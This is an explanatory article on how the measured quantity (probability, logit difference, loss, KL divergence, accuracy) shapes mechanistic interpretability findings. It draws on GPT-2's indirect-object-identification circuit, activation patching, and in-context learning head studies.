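# How the choice of measured quantity shapes interpretability findings

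## What is measured when a researcher looks inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by how its internal parts interact. A typical finding is that one component copies a name to the end of a sentence, or that another detects that a word has occurred before. To reach such a finding, a researcher has to choose which number will count as evidence, which parts to compare, and how to remove a part or replace its value with a different one. Competent researchers make these choices differently, and the finding can change as a result.

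The evidence on how much the choice of measured quantity changes findings comes mostly from transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A surprisingly large share comes from one model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers have studied its internals so often that it still serves as the field's standard test model.

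### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it computes nothing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

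$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f$ from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The final vector is therefore a plain sum of the original token vector and everything the layers wrote. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. A head gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a weighted average of what it reads there and writes the result at the current position:

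$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads, and $W_O$ determines how it writes. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. Some papers use the word more loosely, such as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which calls any single entry of an activation vector a neuron.

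A direction is a weighted combination of such entries, $d = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2 + \dots$, with the same weights for every input. A neuron is the special case with all the weight on one entry. Single entries have no special standing in the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out. There are infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs a procedure to pick out the interesting ones. One option is a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features.

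Researchers have not settled which of these units is the right one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat dividing a network into parts as the first step in reverse engineering it. They doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the natural parts, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span layers.

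At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

### The numbers a researcher can read off

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability as it was, so only differences between logits carry meaning.

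The other common quantities all derive from these two. Indirect object identification (IOI) provides a simple example for comparing them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.49 and John 0.014, with the rest spread thinly across many other tokens. A researcher then disables one attention head, and the probabilities become 0.404 for Mary and 0.100 for John. These numbers are invented, but those from before the head was disabled are close to the model's real average.

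| Quantity | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p(\text{Mary})$ | 0.49 | 0.404 |
| Loss | $-\ln p(\text{Mary})$ | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Logit difference | $z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$ | 3.56 | 1.40 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$ | 0 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit | 1 | 1 |

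The logit difference has fallen by 61% and the probability by 18%, but the accuracy has not fallen. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, averaged over a large body of text. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two whole distributions, here the original output $P$ and the altered output $Q$. It is zero if they give every token the same probability and positive otherwise, whether the change helped or hurt and whether or not it involved names. It is also asymmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

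Published figures for how well GPT-2 small performs the IOI task range from 49% to 99%, partly because they measure different quantities. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a mean probability of 49% for the correct name, and the model preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model. Most of the gap between 80% and 99.3% probably arises because the higher figure compares only the two names, while an ordinary accuracy score also counts a miss when some third token, such as "the", ranks first. The sentences may also have differed.

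### Swapping and removing parts

To find out which part produced a score, researchers intervene on the parts. The standard method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model. For the IOI task they go like this:

1. Clean run. Give the model "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" and store its activations.
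2. Corrupted run. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and record the output.
3. Patched run. Give the model the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value stored in the clean run.

If the patched run moves the output back towards "Mary", the head carries something that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual score is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

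with $LD$ the logit difference between Mary and John. With made-up values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and −1.4 for the patched run, the score is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3, and the head has restored 30% of the behaviour. A researcher can put probability in place of the logit difference and take the plain change, $P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, or measure how much closer the patch brings the output to the clean distribution in KL divergence.

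One can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the opposite direction denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component works only if inputs A and B are both intact. Restoring just one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both inputs. Corrupting either one stops the component, so noising finds both. If instead either input is enough, denoising finds both and noising misses both, because the component still works when only one is corrupted. Denoising thus tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

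The choice of corrupted sentence matters just as much, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This will find parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians but miss parts that encode that the answer should be a country, since those parts do the same thing in both runs.

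Ablation is simpler. It takes one run on the clean prompt (plus a normal run for comparison), with a part's activation replaced by some fixed or borrowed value. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of the replacement as

$$IE = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(do(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

where $m$ is the measured quantity, $x$ the input, $V$ the part, $v$ its natural activation and $v'$ the replacement. The formula is useful because it keeps every choice in view: change $m$, $V$, $x$ or $v'$ and the effect may change too. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a value from another input, and these can give very different results. Wang and colleagues used an average. Zero, they argued, is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a constant. They took their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the information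 that a name belongs in a certain place and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

Ablation can also test a whole circuit at once. Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, run the task, and compare the result with the full model's.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small solves the task. A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and saying the one that is left. The researchers found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. In the table, IO stands for the indirect object (Mary), and S1 and S2 for the first and second mention of the subject (John).

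| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at the token after S1 that John came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend back to S1 and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from John |
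| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to Mary and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. The researchers replaced each head's output with its value on a sentence with other names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. They call this refinement path patching. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads also copy names in general. For more than 95% of the names tested, the name a head reads is among its five most favoured tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

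Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 had the opposite effect and raised the logit difference, which means these two heads make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge and so avoid a very large loss when it is wrong. More recent work, such as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), describes 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, meaning that it makes the model less likely to output a word it was about to copy from earlier in the text. Such heads complicate measuring a circuit, because leaving them out improves the score.

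The effect of a component, including its sign, can also depend on which other components have been removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, including the backup heads, compensated. Under that ablation, the contribution of head 10.7 changed from negative to positive.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. It checks its own algorithms by how much the top heads they find overlap with the classes Wang and colleagues named. Because the 2022 circuit is now used as a standard, the choices that went into it also affect which new methods look correct.

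### A finding as the output of a specification

Those choices can be written out. Let $M$ be a model and $s$ a specification, meaning one complete set of analytic choices. Then

$$\text{finding} = \varphi(C(s, M))$$

where $C(s, M)$ is the set of parts that the analysis selects, with their effects, and $\varphi$ is the step from that result to a sentence in a paper. The notation adapts that of Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, who studied how circuit findings vary across such specifications. A specification contains at least these choices:

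- the measured quantity, such as logit difference or probability;
- the unit, such as heads, neurons or whole layers;
- the ablation or patch, including the replacement value and the direction;
- the data, meaning the prompts and any corrupted versions of them;
- the aggregation, for example whether to average the effects over prompts first and normalise afterwards, or the reverse;
- the threshold above which a part counts as important.

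Mahale's own list has eight entries. It separates the corrupted prompts from the wording of the task, and adds the random seed and the objective that the search algorithm optimises. Mahale also fixes $\varphi$ in advance as published code, whereas in most papers the author makes that last step by judgement.

Wang and colleagues measured logit difference, averaged over prompts built from 15 sentence templates. They studied attention heads at particular token positions and used mean ablation over three-name sentences. Some of these choices were only loosely constrained. For example, the eight backup heads are those outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a selection the researchers call arbitrary. A different threshold would have changed the number of heads in the circuit from 26.

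### Four grades of choice dependence

How much a change of specification matters depends on how far it reaches, and it is useful to separate four grades.

In the first grade the number moves and the claim survives. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer. They patched in activations from a second sentence and counted a success when the model gave that sentence's answer; a set qualifies if its success rate clears a threshold. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while five models with the same architecture, which differ from each other only in random seed, need two each. At a stricter threshold of 0.95 some of the five need three. The count shifts, but it remains true that a handful of heads is enough. (The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues are no contradiction. That circuit has to perform the task with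 all other heads ablated, and it includes the backups.)

The choice of measured quantity can change how the parts of a model rank in importance. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, their patching experiments missed most of the three name mover heads, because the heads' effects were less than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. A researcher who ran only the first experiment could reasonably have left the name movers off the list of important heads.

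The third grade is a reversal of the stated conclusion. Mahale ran 15,840 specifications on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, each combining choices from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a claim. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in early layers, spread over many parts. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is in late layers, in a few parts. Some of this conflict comes from comparing large circuits with small ones, but 27% of pairs of specifications still disagreed about location when circuit size was held fixed. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

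In the fourth grade, the fault lies within a single specification, because $\varphi(C(s, M))$ comes out the same whatever mechanism $M$ contains. Patching a whole layer is the plainest example. All information passes through the residual stream, so if a researcher overwrites the stream after layer 6, at every position, with its values from another prompt, the model will produce exactly the output for that other prompt. Mueller and colleagues call the layer a causal bottleneck for this reason. The same would happen at layer 3 or layer 10, and in a network with random weights, so the result is no evidence that layer 6 does anything in particular.

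Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the IOI sentence with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005 in the corrupted run. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower it by more than 0.0005, and both negative name movers did not show up in the results. The same experiment detects them when it is scored by logit difference.

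## Why do probability, logits and loss disagree about what matters?

Measuring probability hid the negative name movers in that experiment because the probability was already too close to zero to fall much. The same problem occurs in milder form across the whole range of probabilities. A part can change a logit by the same amount on two prompts but change the probability a lot on one and negligibly on the other.

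### One push, three starting points

Suppose a part adds an amount $\delta$ to the logit of the correct token and leaves all the other logits alone. If the token had probability $p$ before, softmax gives it

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

afterwards. With $\delta = 2$, the outcome depends heavily on $p$:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in logit | Change in probability | Fall in loss | KL divergence |
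|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2 | 0.6 points | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| 26.9% | 73.1% | 2 | 46.2 points | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 95.0% | 99.3% | 2 | 4.3 points | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The three effects are equal in logits. In probability, the second is about 73 times the first, but in loss the first is larger, at 2.0 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm) against 1.0 for the second. Adding 2 to the logit raises probability most when the token starts at 26.9%, because it then ends as far above 50% as it began below it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with rounder numbers, noting that adding 2 can change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

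The derivatives show where each quantity is sensitive. For a small change in the correct logit $z$,

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d \ln p}{dz} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d\,LD}{dz} = 1$$

The same small increase in a token's logit changes its probability most at 50% and hardly at all near 0 or 1. It raises the log probability, which is loss with the sign reversed, by almost the full amount while $p$ is small and by almost nothing as $p$ approaches 1. It raises the logit difference between that token and an alternative by the full amount at any probability. All three measures are correct, but probability is the one to use for finding how often the model will write "Mary", and logits are usually better for finding what a head contributed inside the network.

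On a single prompt, if each part acts only on the correct logit, the parts rank in the same order under all three quantities, because raising that logit always raises the probability and lowers the loss. The gaps between parts differ, however, which can change a finding if the researcher keeps only parts above a threshold. Averaging over prompts can change the order as well. Suppose head A adds 2 to the correct logit on prompts where the correct token starts at 0.1% probability, and head B adds 1.5 on prompts where it starts at 26.9%. Head A has the larger effect on the logit and on loss (2.0 nats against 0.8), but head B has the larger effect on probability (35 percentage points against 0.6). The order can also change when parts move the logits of other tokens, which real parts nearly always do.

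### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda measured how much this matters for a well-known finding. Meng and colleagues had argued in 2022 that GPT-style models recall a fact about a subject in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested the part about the last token on GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family. They used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". To corrupt a prompt, they either swapped in the other subject or added random noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token position, and added up the effects over all layers. This is the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens:

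| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the top-ranked position depends on which quantity is measured. Probability also gives the last subject token more weight than logit difference does with other window sizes and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

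The curve of the softmax function probably explains much of the gap. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL's logit for the right answer is on average 6.85 higher than its logit for the other prompt's answer, so after a swap the wrong answer should lead by about as much. If these were the only two possible answers, a patch that restores a quarter of the logit difference would raise the right answer's probability from 0.1% to about 3%, and a patch that restores half would raise it to 50%. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logits but about 16 times as large in probability. Any position with a moderately larger effect than its neighbours will therefore stand out sharply in a plot of probability. The last subject token still matters when the effect is measured in logits, but not far more than the rest of the name.

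### The floor under probability

In the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda missed one head because probability can't fall below zero, even though the corruption was fairly mild. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer kept an average probability of 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability by at least 0.027 to be detected, and it could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, nearly three quarters of the available probability, and was missed. Head 10.7 narrowly met the threshold. Under noise, the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, which left more room for a decrease, and both heads were detected.

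With a baseline probability of 0.03, a harmful head can still be detected, though barely. When all three names are replaced, the baseline is 0.0005, and any detection threshold larger than that excludes every harmful part, because the probability can't fall below zero. A plot with no harmful heads is then no evidence about whether the model has any. Comparing the baseline with the threshold takes no extra experiment, since the baseline is already measured in the corrupted run.

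Helpful heads go missing too, though nothing forces it. Zhang and Nanda ran further head-patching experiments on two other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. In the docstring task, a four-layer model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. These are the heads they detected when they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens:

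| Experiment | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second subject replaced | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 |
| IOI, first subject and indirect object replaced | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; harmful: 10.7 |
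| Docstring, last position | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

In all four rows, logit difference finds every head that probability finds. This does not hold when noise is used instead of replacement. The extra heads that logit difference finds are not necessarily correct, since a more sensitive measure can also pick up more parts that do not belong. But in the second row they are the remaining name movers and both negative name movers, and other evidence supports including them.

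KL divergence also missed both negative name movers in that second row. The floor cannot explain this, because KL contains the logarithm of the patched probability, and that logarithm can fall without limit. So this miss depends on the model's behavior and the threshold, whereas the miss by probability at 0.0005 follows from arithmetic.

Dividing the change in probability by the baseline exaggerates effects at small baselines, which the plain change ignores. In a 2023 study of arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues scored patches partly by this relative change, $(P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}})/P_{\text{corrupted}}$. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis with replaced numbers, they got an extremely sharp peak and traced it to the denominator, which is usually tiny. In the worked example above, the push of 2 raises a probability of 0.1% by 634% and one of 26.9% by 172%.

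### What the logit difference cancels

The main argument for the logit difference comes from the structure of the network. Let $h$ be the final vector and $u_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. As *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) sets out, the log probability of a token is $h \cdot u_t - C$, where $C$ depends on every logit in the vocabulary. Subtracting one log probability from another removes $C$:

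$$\ln p(\text{Mary}) - \ln p(\text{John}) = h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

The logit difference is linear in $h$, and $h$ is the sum of what all the components wrote, so each component adds its own amount to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. Its effect on the logit difference is 1 whatever the rest of the model is doing, but its effect on the probability would depend on which other patches were applied.

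The subtraction also cancels the effect of any part that raises both answers equally. In the IOI example, Mary has a probability of 0.49 and John 0.014. Suppose the remaining probability is on words that are not names. Adding a head that raises every name by 2 logits then increases Mary's probability to 0.86, lowers the loss from 0.71 to 0.15, and gives a KL divergence of 0.43 from the original output, but the logit difference stays at 3.56. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head should not count as part of the IOI circuit, because it does nothing to choose between the names. That is reasonable if the question is how the model picks Mary over John. But the head also helps explain why the model writes "Mary" rather than "the", and the logit difference does not show this.

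A more serious weakness is that the logit difference rises just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for denoising, where the corrupted model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. As an extreme case, suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3.56 and the corrupted run −3.56, and a patch damages the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens get the same logit. The logit difference is then 0, so the usual score is 3.56 / 7.12, or 50% of the behaviour restored, even though the probability of "Mary" is 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits or log probabilities separately, which exposes the problem.

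The logit difference also needs a wrong answer to subtract. IOI supplies one, but many tasks do not, and adding noise to a prompt does not create one either. (Zhang and Nanda borrowed the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt.) Researchers have several ways around this:

- *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in one of ten classes, and subtracts the average logit of the nine other classes. No one has to choose a rival, but a class the model would never pick then counts as much as the closest competitor.
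- Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, adds up the probabilities of four ways to say yes and four ways to say no, and takes the difference of the logarithms.
- Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the logit difference only when each answer is a single token. For tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where many verbs would do, they use a difference of summed probabilities.

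Zhang and Nanda summed raw logits over groups of answers for the greater-than task. If there are more correct years than incorrect ones, adding 1 to every logit changes the score without changing the model's behaviour. Centring the logits on zero first, which some interpretability software does by default, removes this arbitrary shift. Shi's version doesn't have this problem because it starts from probabilities.

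### Log probability and loss

Log probability can be measured without choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it has no lower bound. The fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 that kept head 11.10 below the threshold is a drop of about 1.3 nats in log probability, if one treats the averages as values from a single prompt. A researcher can also compare an effect on one task with the model's loss on ordinary text.

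Its behaviour under small changes follows from a formula that *ACE* (2025), a method for editing facts in language models, derives to score neurons:

$$\Delta \ln p_w \approx (1-p_w)\,\delta_w - \sum_{t \neq w} p_t\,\delta_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the change in its logit. The first term is the effect of raising the logit of the correct token $w$, and it vanishes as $p_w$ approaches 1. Heimersheim and Nanda show this saturation in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Log probability levels off after layer 17, although the answer's logit can still grow relative to the others. When a model already predicts the correct token with near certainty, loss therefore makes useful components appear to have no effect.

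The second term is the effect of other tokens. If a rival has a probability of 0.4, lowering its logit by 0.1 raises the log probability of the right answer by about 0.04. So a part that raises Mary's logit and a part that lowers John's can get the same score, though their mechanisms presumably differ. Log probability is also higher when a head raises the logits of every name.

Log probability has no lower bound, so a few prompts can dominate the average loss over a varied dataset. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 50% to 0.01% on one prompt, that prompt adds 8.5 nats to the total loss, as much as 85 prompts on which the loss rises by 0.1 nats each.

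### KL divergence

KL divergence can be measured without naming a right or wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues recommended it in 2023 partly because it penalises gains in performance as well as losses, so leaving out heads that harm the task does not improve a circuit's score. But KL also registers changes unrelated to the task, which may be why it was the only metric to flag the copy-suppression head 10.7 in the greater-than experiment.

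Small effects nearly disappear in KL. For a push of $\delta$ on one token,

$$KL = \ln(1 - p + p e^{\delta}) - p\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

and halving the push divides the divergence by about four. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) ran into a consequence of this. Researchers had pushed a model's activations further and further from their normal values and looked for plateaus, stretches where the output hardly changes. KL produced a flat stretch followed by a steep rise even when the push came at the final layer, right before the unembedding, where no later layer remained to absorb it. At least part of the plateau may therefore come from the measure. In this case the broader results held up, because KL and a plain distance between activations gave similar comparisons between types of activation.

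Attribution patching, a popular method, fails when the measured quantity is KL from the original output, because of KL's quadratic shape. The method saves time by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the measured quantity. KL is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so every slope there is zero, and every part of every model would get a score of zero. Like the probability floor, this result is forced by the choice of quantity. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out the problem and uses task-specific quantities instead. Newer methods average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, most of which are not at the minimum.

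KL can also fail numerically. Wu and colleagues found that rounding gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero in Pythia-160M, a small open model, which made the divergence infinite. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which examines whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, found that KL became unstable after reinforcement learning had made the answers almost certain. Some large values seemed to come from comparing two very peaked distributions, and the study used a gradient-based score as its main measure in such cases.

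### Accuracy

Accuracy changes only when the top-ranked token changes. When many parts of the model each contribute a little, measuring accuracy can hide all of their effects, or make the one that happens to change the top-ranked token seem responsible for the whole change. In the Eiffel Tower example, the rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15 and is flat elsewhere, while the logit difference changes gradually before and after that layer.

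Shi's experiments show how much logit difference and accuracy can diverge in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Shi added to the residual stream a direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. The average logit difference between yes and no moved by 0.6 to 2.9, depending on the group of questions, while overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the logit shifts ran in opposite directions for the two kinds of question and some of their effects on overall accuracy would have cancelled.

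Accuracy suits the end of an investigation better than the beginning. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous quantities for finding the parts of a circuit, but accept accuracy for checking that the model still gets the answer right with the finished circuit. They expect the choice of quantity to matter less at that stage, since a correct circuit should do well on any of these measures.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

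Direct comparisons on models of more than a few billion parameters are rare. Zhang and Nanda stopped at 6 billion. Shi studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but did not run the analysis with both probabilities and logits. Shi does give a reason to expect the same problem in these models. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the test examples, so Shi expected changes in probability to be negligible. This is right for examples with probabilities close to zero but too strong for those near 0.1, where an increase of 2 logits raises the probability to 0.45.

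Other recent work suggests that the choice of quantity sometimes makes little difference. Wu and colleagues repeated experiments with KL divergence, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and their conclusions did not change qualitatively. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to patch when building models of intermediate size. KL divergence from a "teacher" model and perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, gave similar results on classification tasks, though KL was more consistent when the models had to generate text. Both did much better than cosine similarity. The paper's explanation is that a strong teacher's predictions are close to the true text, so the two quantities carry almost the same signal. That agreement depends on the teacher, and would not extend to a task where the model is often wrong.

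Researchers have moved towards using the logit difference, but practice still varies. The MIB benchmark for circuit discovery, used in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scores circuits by logit difference. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports three results for its experiments on Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B: the change in probability, a relative logit difference, and the share of questions on which the correct token ranked first. In Mahale's 2026 study of GPT-2 small, fixing the measured quantity reduced contradictory claims more than fixing any other single choice, but 59% of pairs of specifications still disagreed. That study compared logit difference and KL with two measures of explanation quality, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and did not include probability.

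## Do the important parts change with how performance is scored?

Probability, logits and loss are different ways to measure the same output. Researchers also have to decide what counts as doing well at a task, and different choices have led to opposite conclusions about which attention heads a model needs. The best-documented case is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights.

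### In-context learning as a fall in loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguished two ways to measure this ability. One is to show the model a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and check whether it gets the next one right. This is few-shot learning. The other is to take ordinary text and measure how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. They chose the second because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and accepted that it does not isolate any particular skill. With $L_t$ as the loss at the $t$-th token, averaged over many texts, the score is

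$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order. With the sign used here, which later papers also use, a higher score is better. Olsson and colleagues called the two positions somewhat arbitrary, but they reached the same conclusions with other positions.

The heads they credited are induction heads. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends from the second "Mrs" to the token that followed the first one and raises that token's logit. The researchers identified these heads using random tokens repeated in the same order, where only the repetition helps a model predict the next token.

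The researchers analysed 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed low. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

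The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and rated this evidence as correlational. They still hypothesized that induction heads might be behind most in-context learning in large models.

### Few-shot accuracy and function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the hypothesis by measuring few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, which other researchers had described more recently. The average output of FV heads on a task compactly represents that task, and adding it to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task.

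The procedure for finding FV heads is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much this helps the correct answer.

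In symbols, the FV score of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the head's average output and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. The induction score is simpler. The researchers repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much of its attention each head gave to the token that induction would copy.

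The top 2% of heads by induction score are mostly different from the top 2% by FV score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models the typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of heads. A researcher who ablates the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores will therefore also remove many FV heads, and won't know which type caused the damage.

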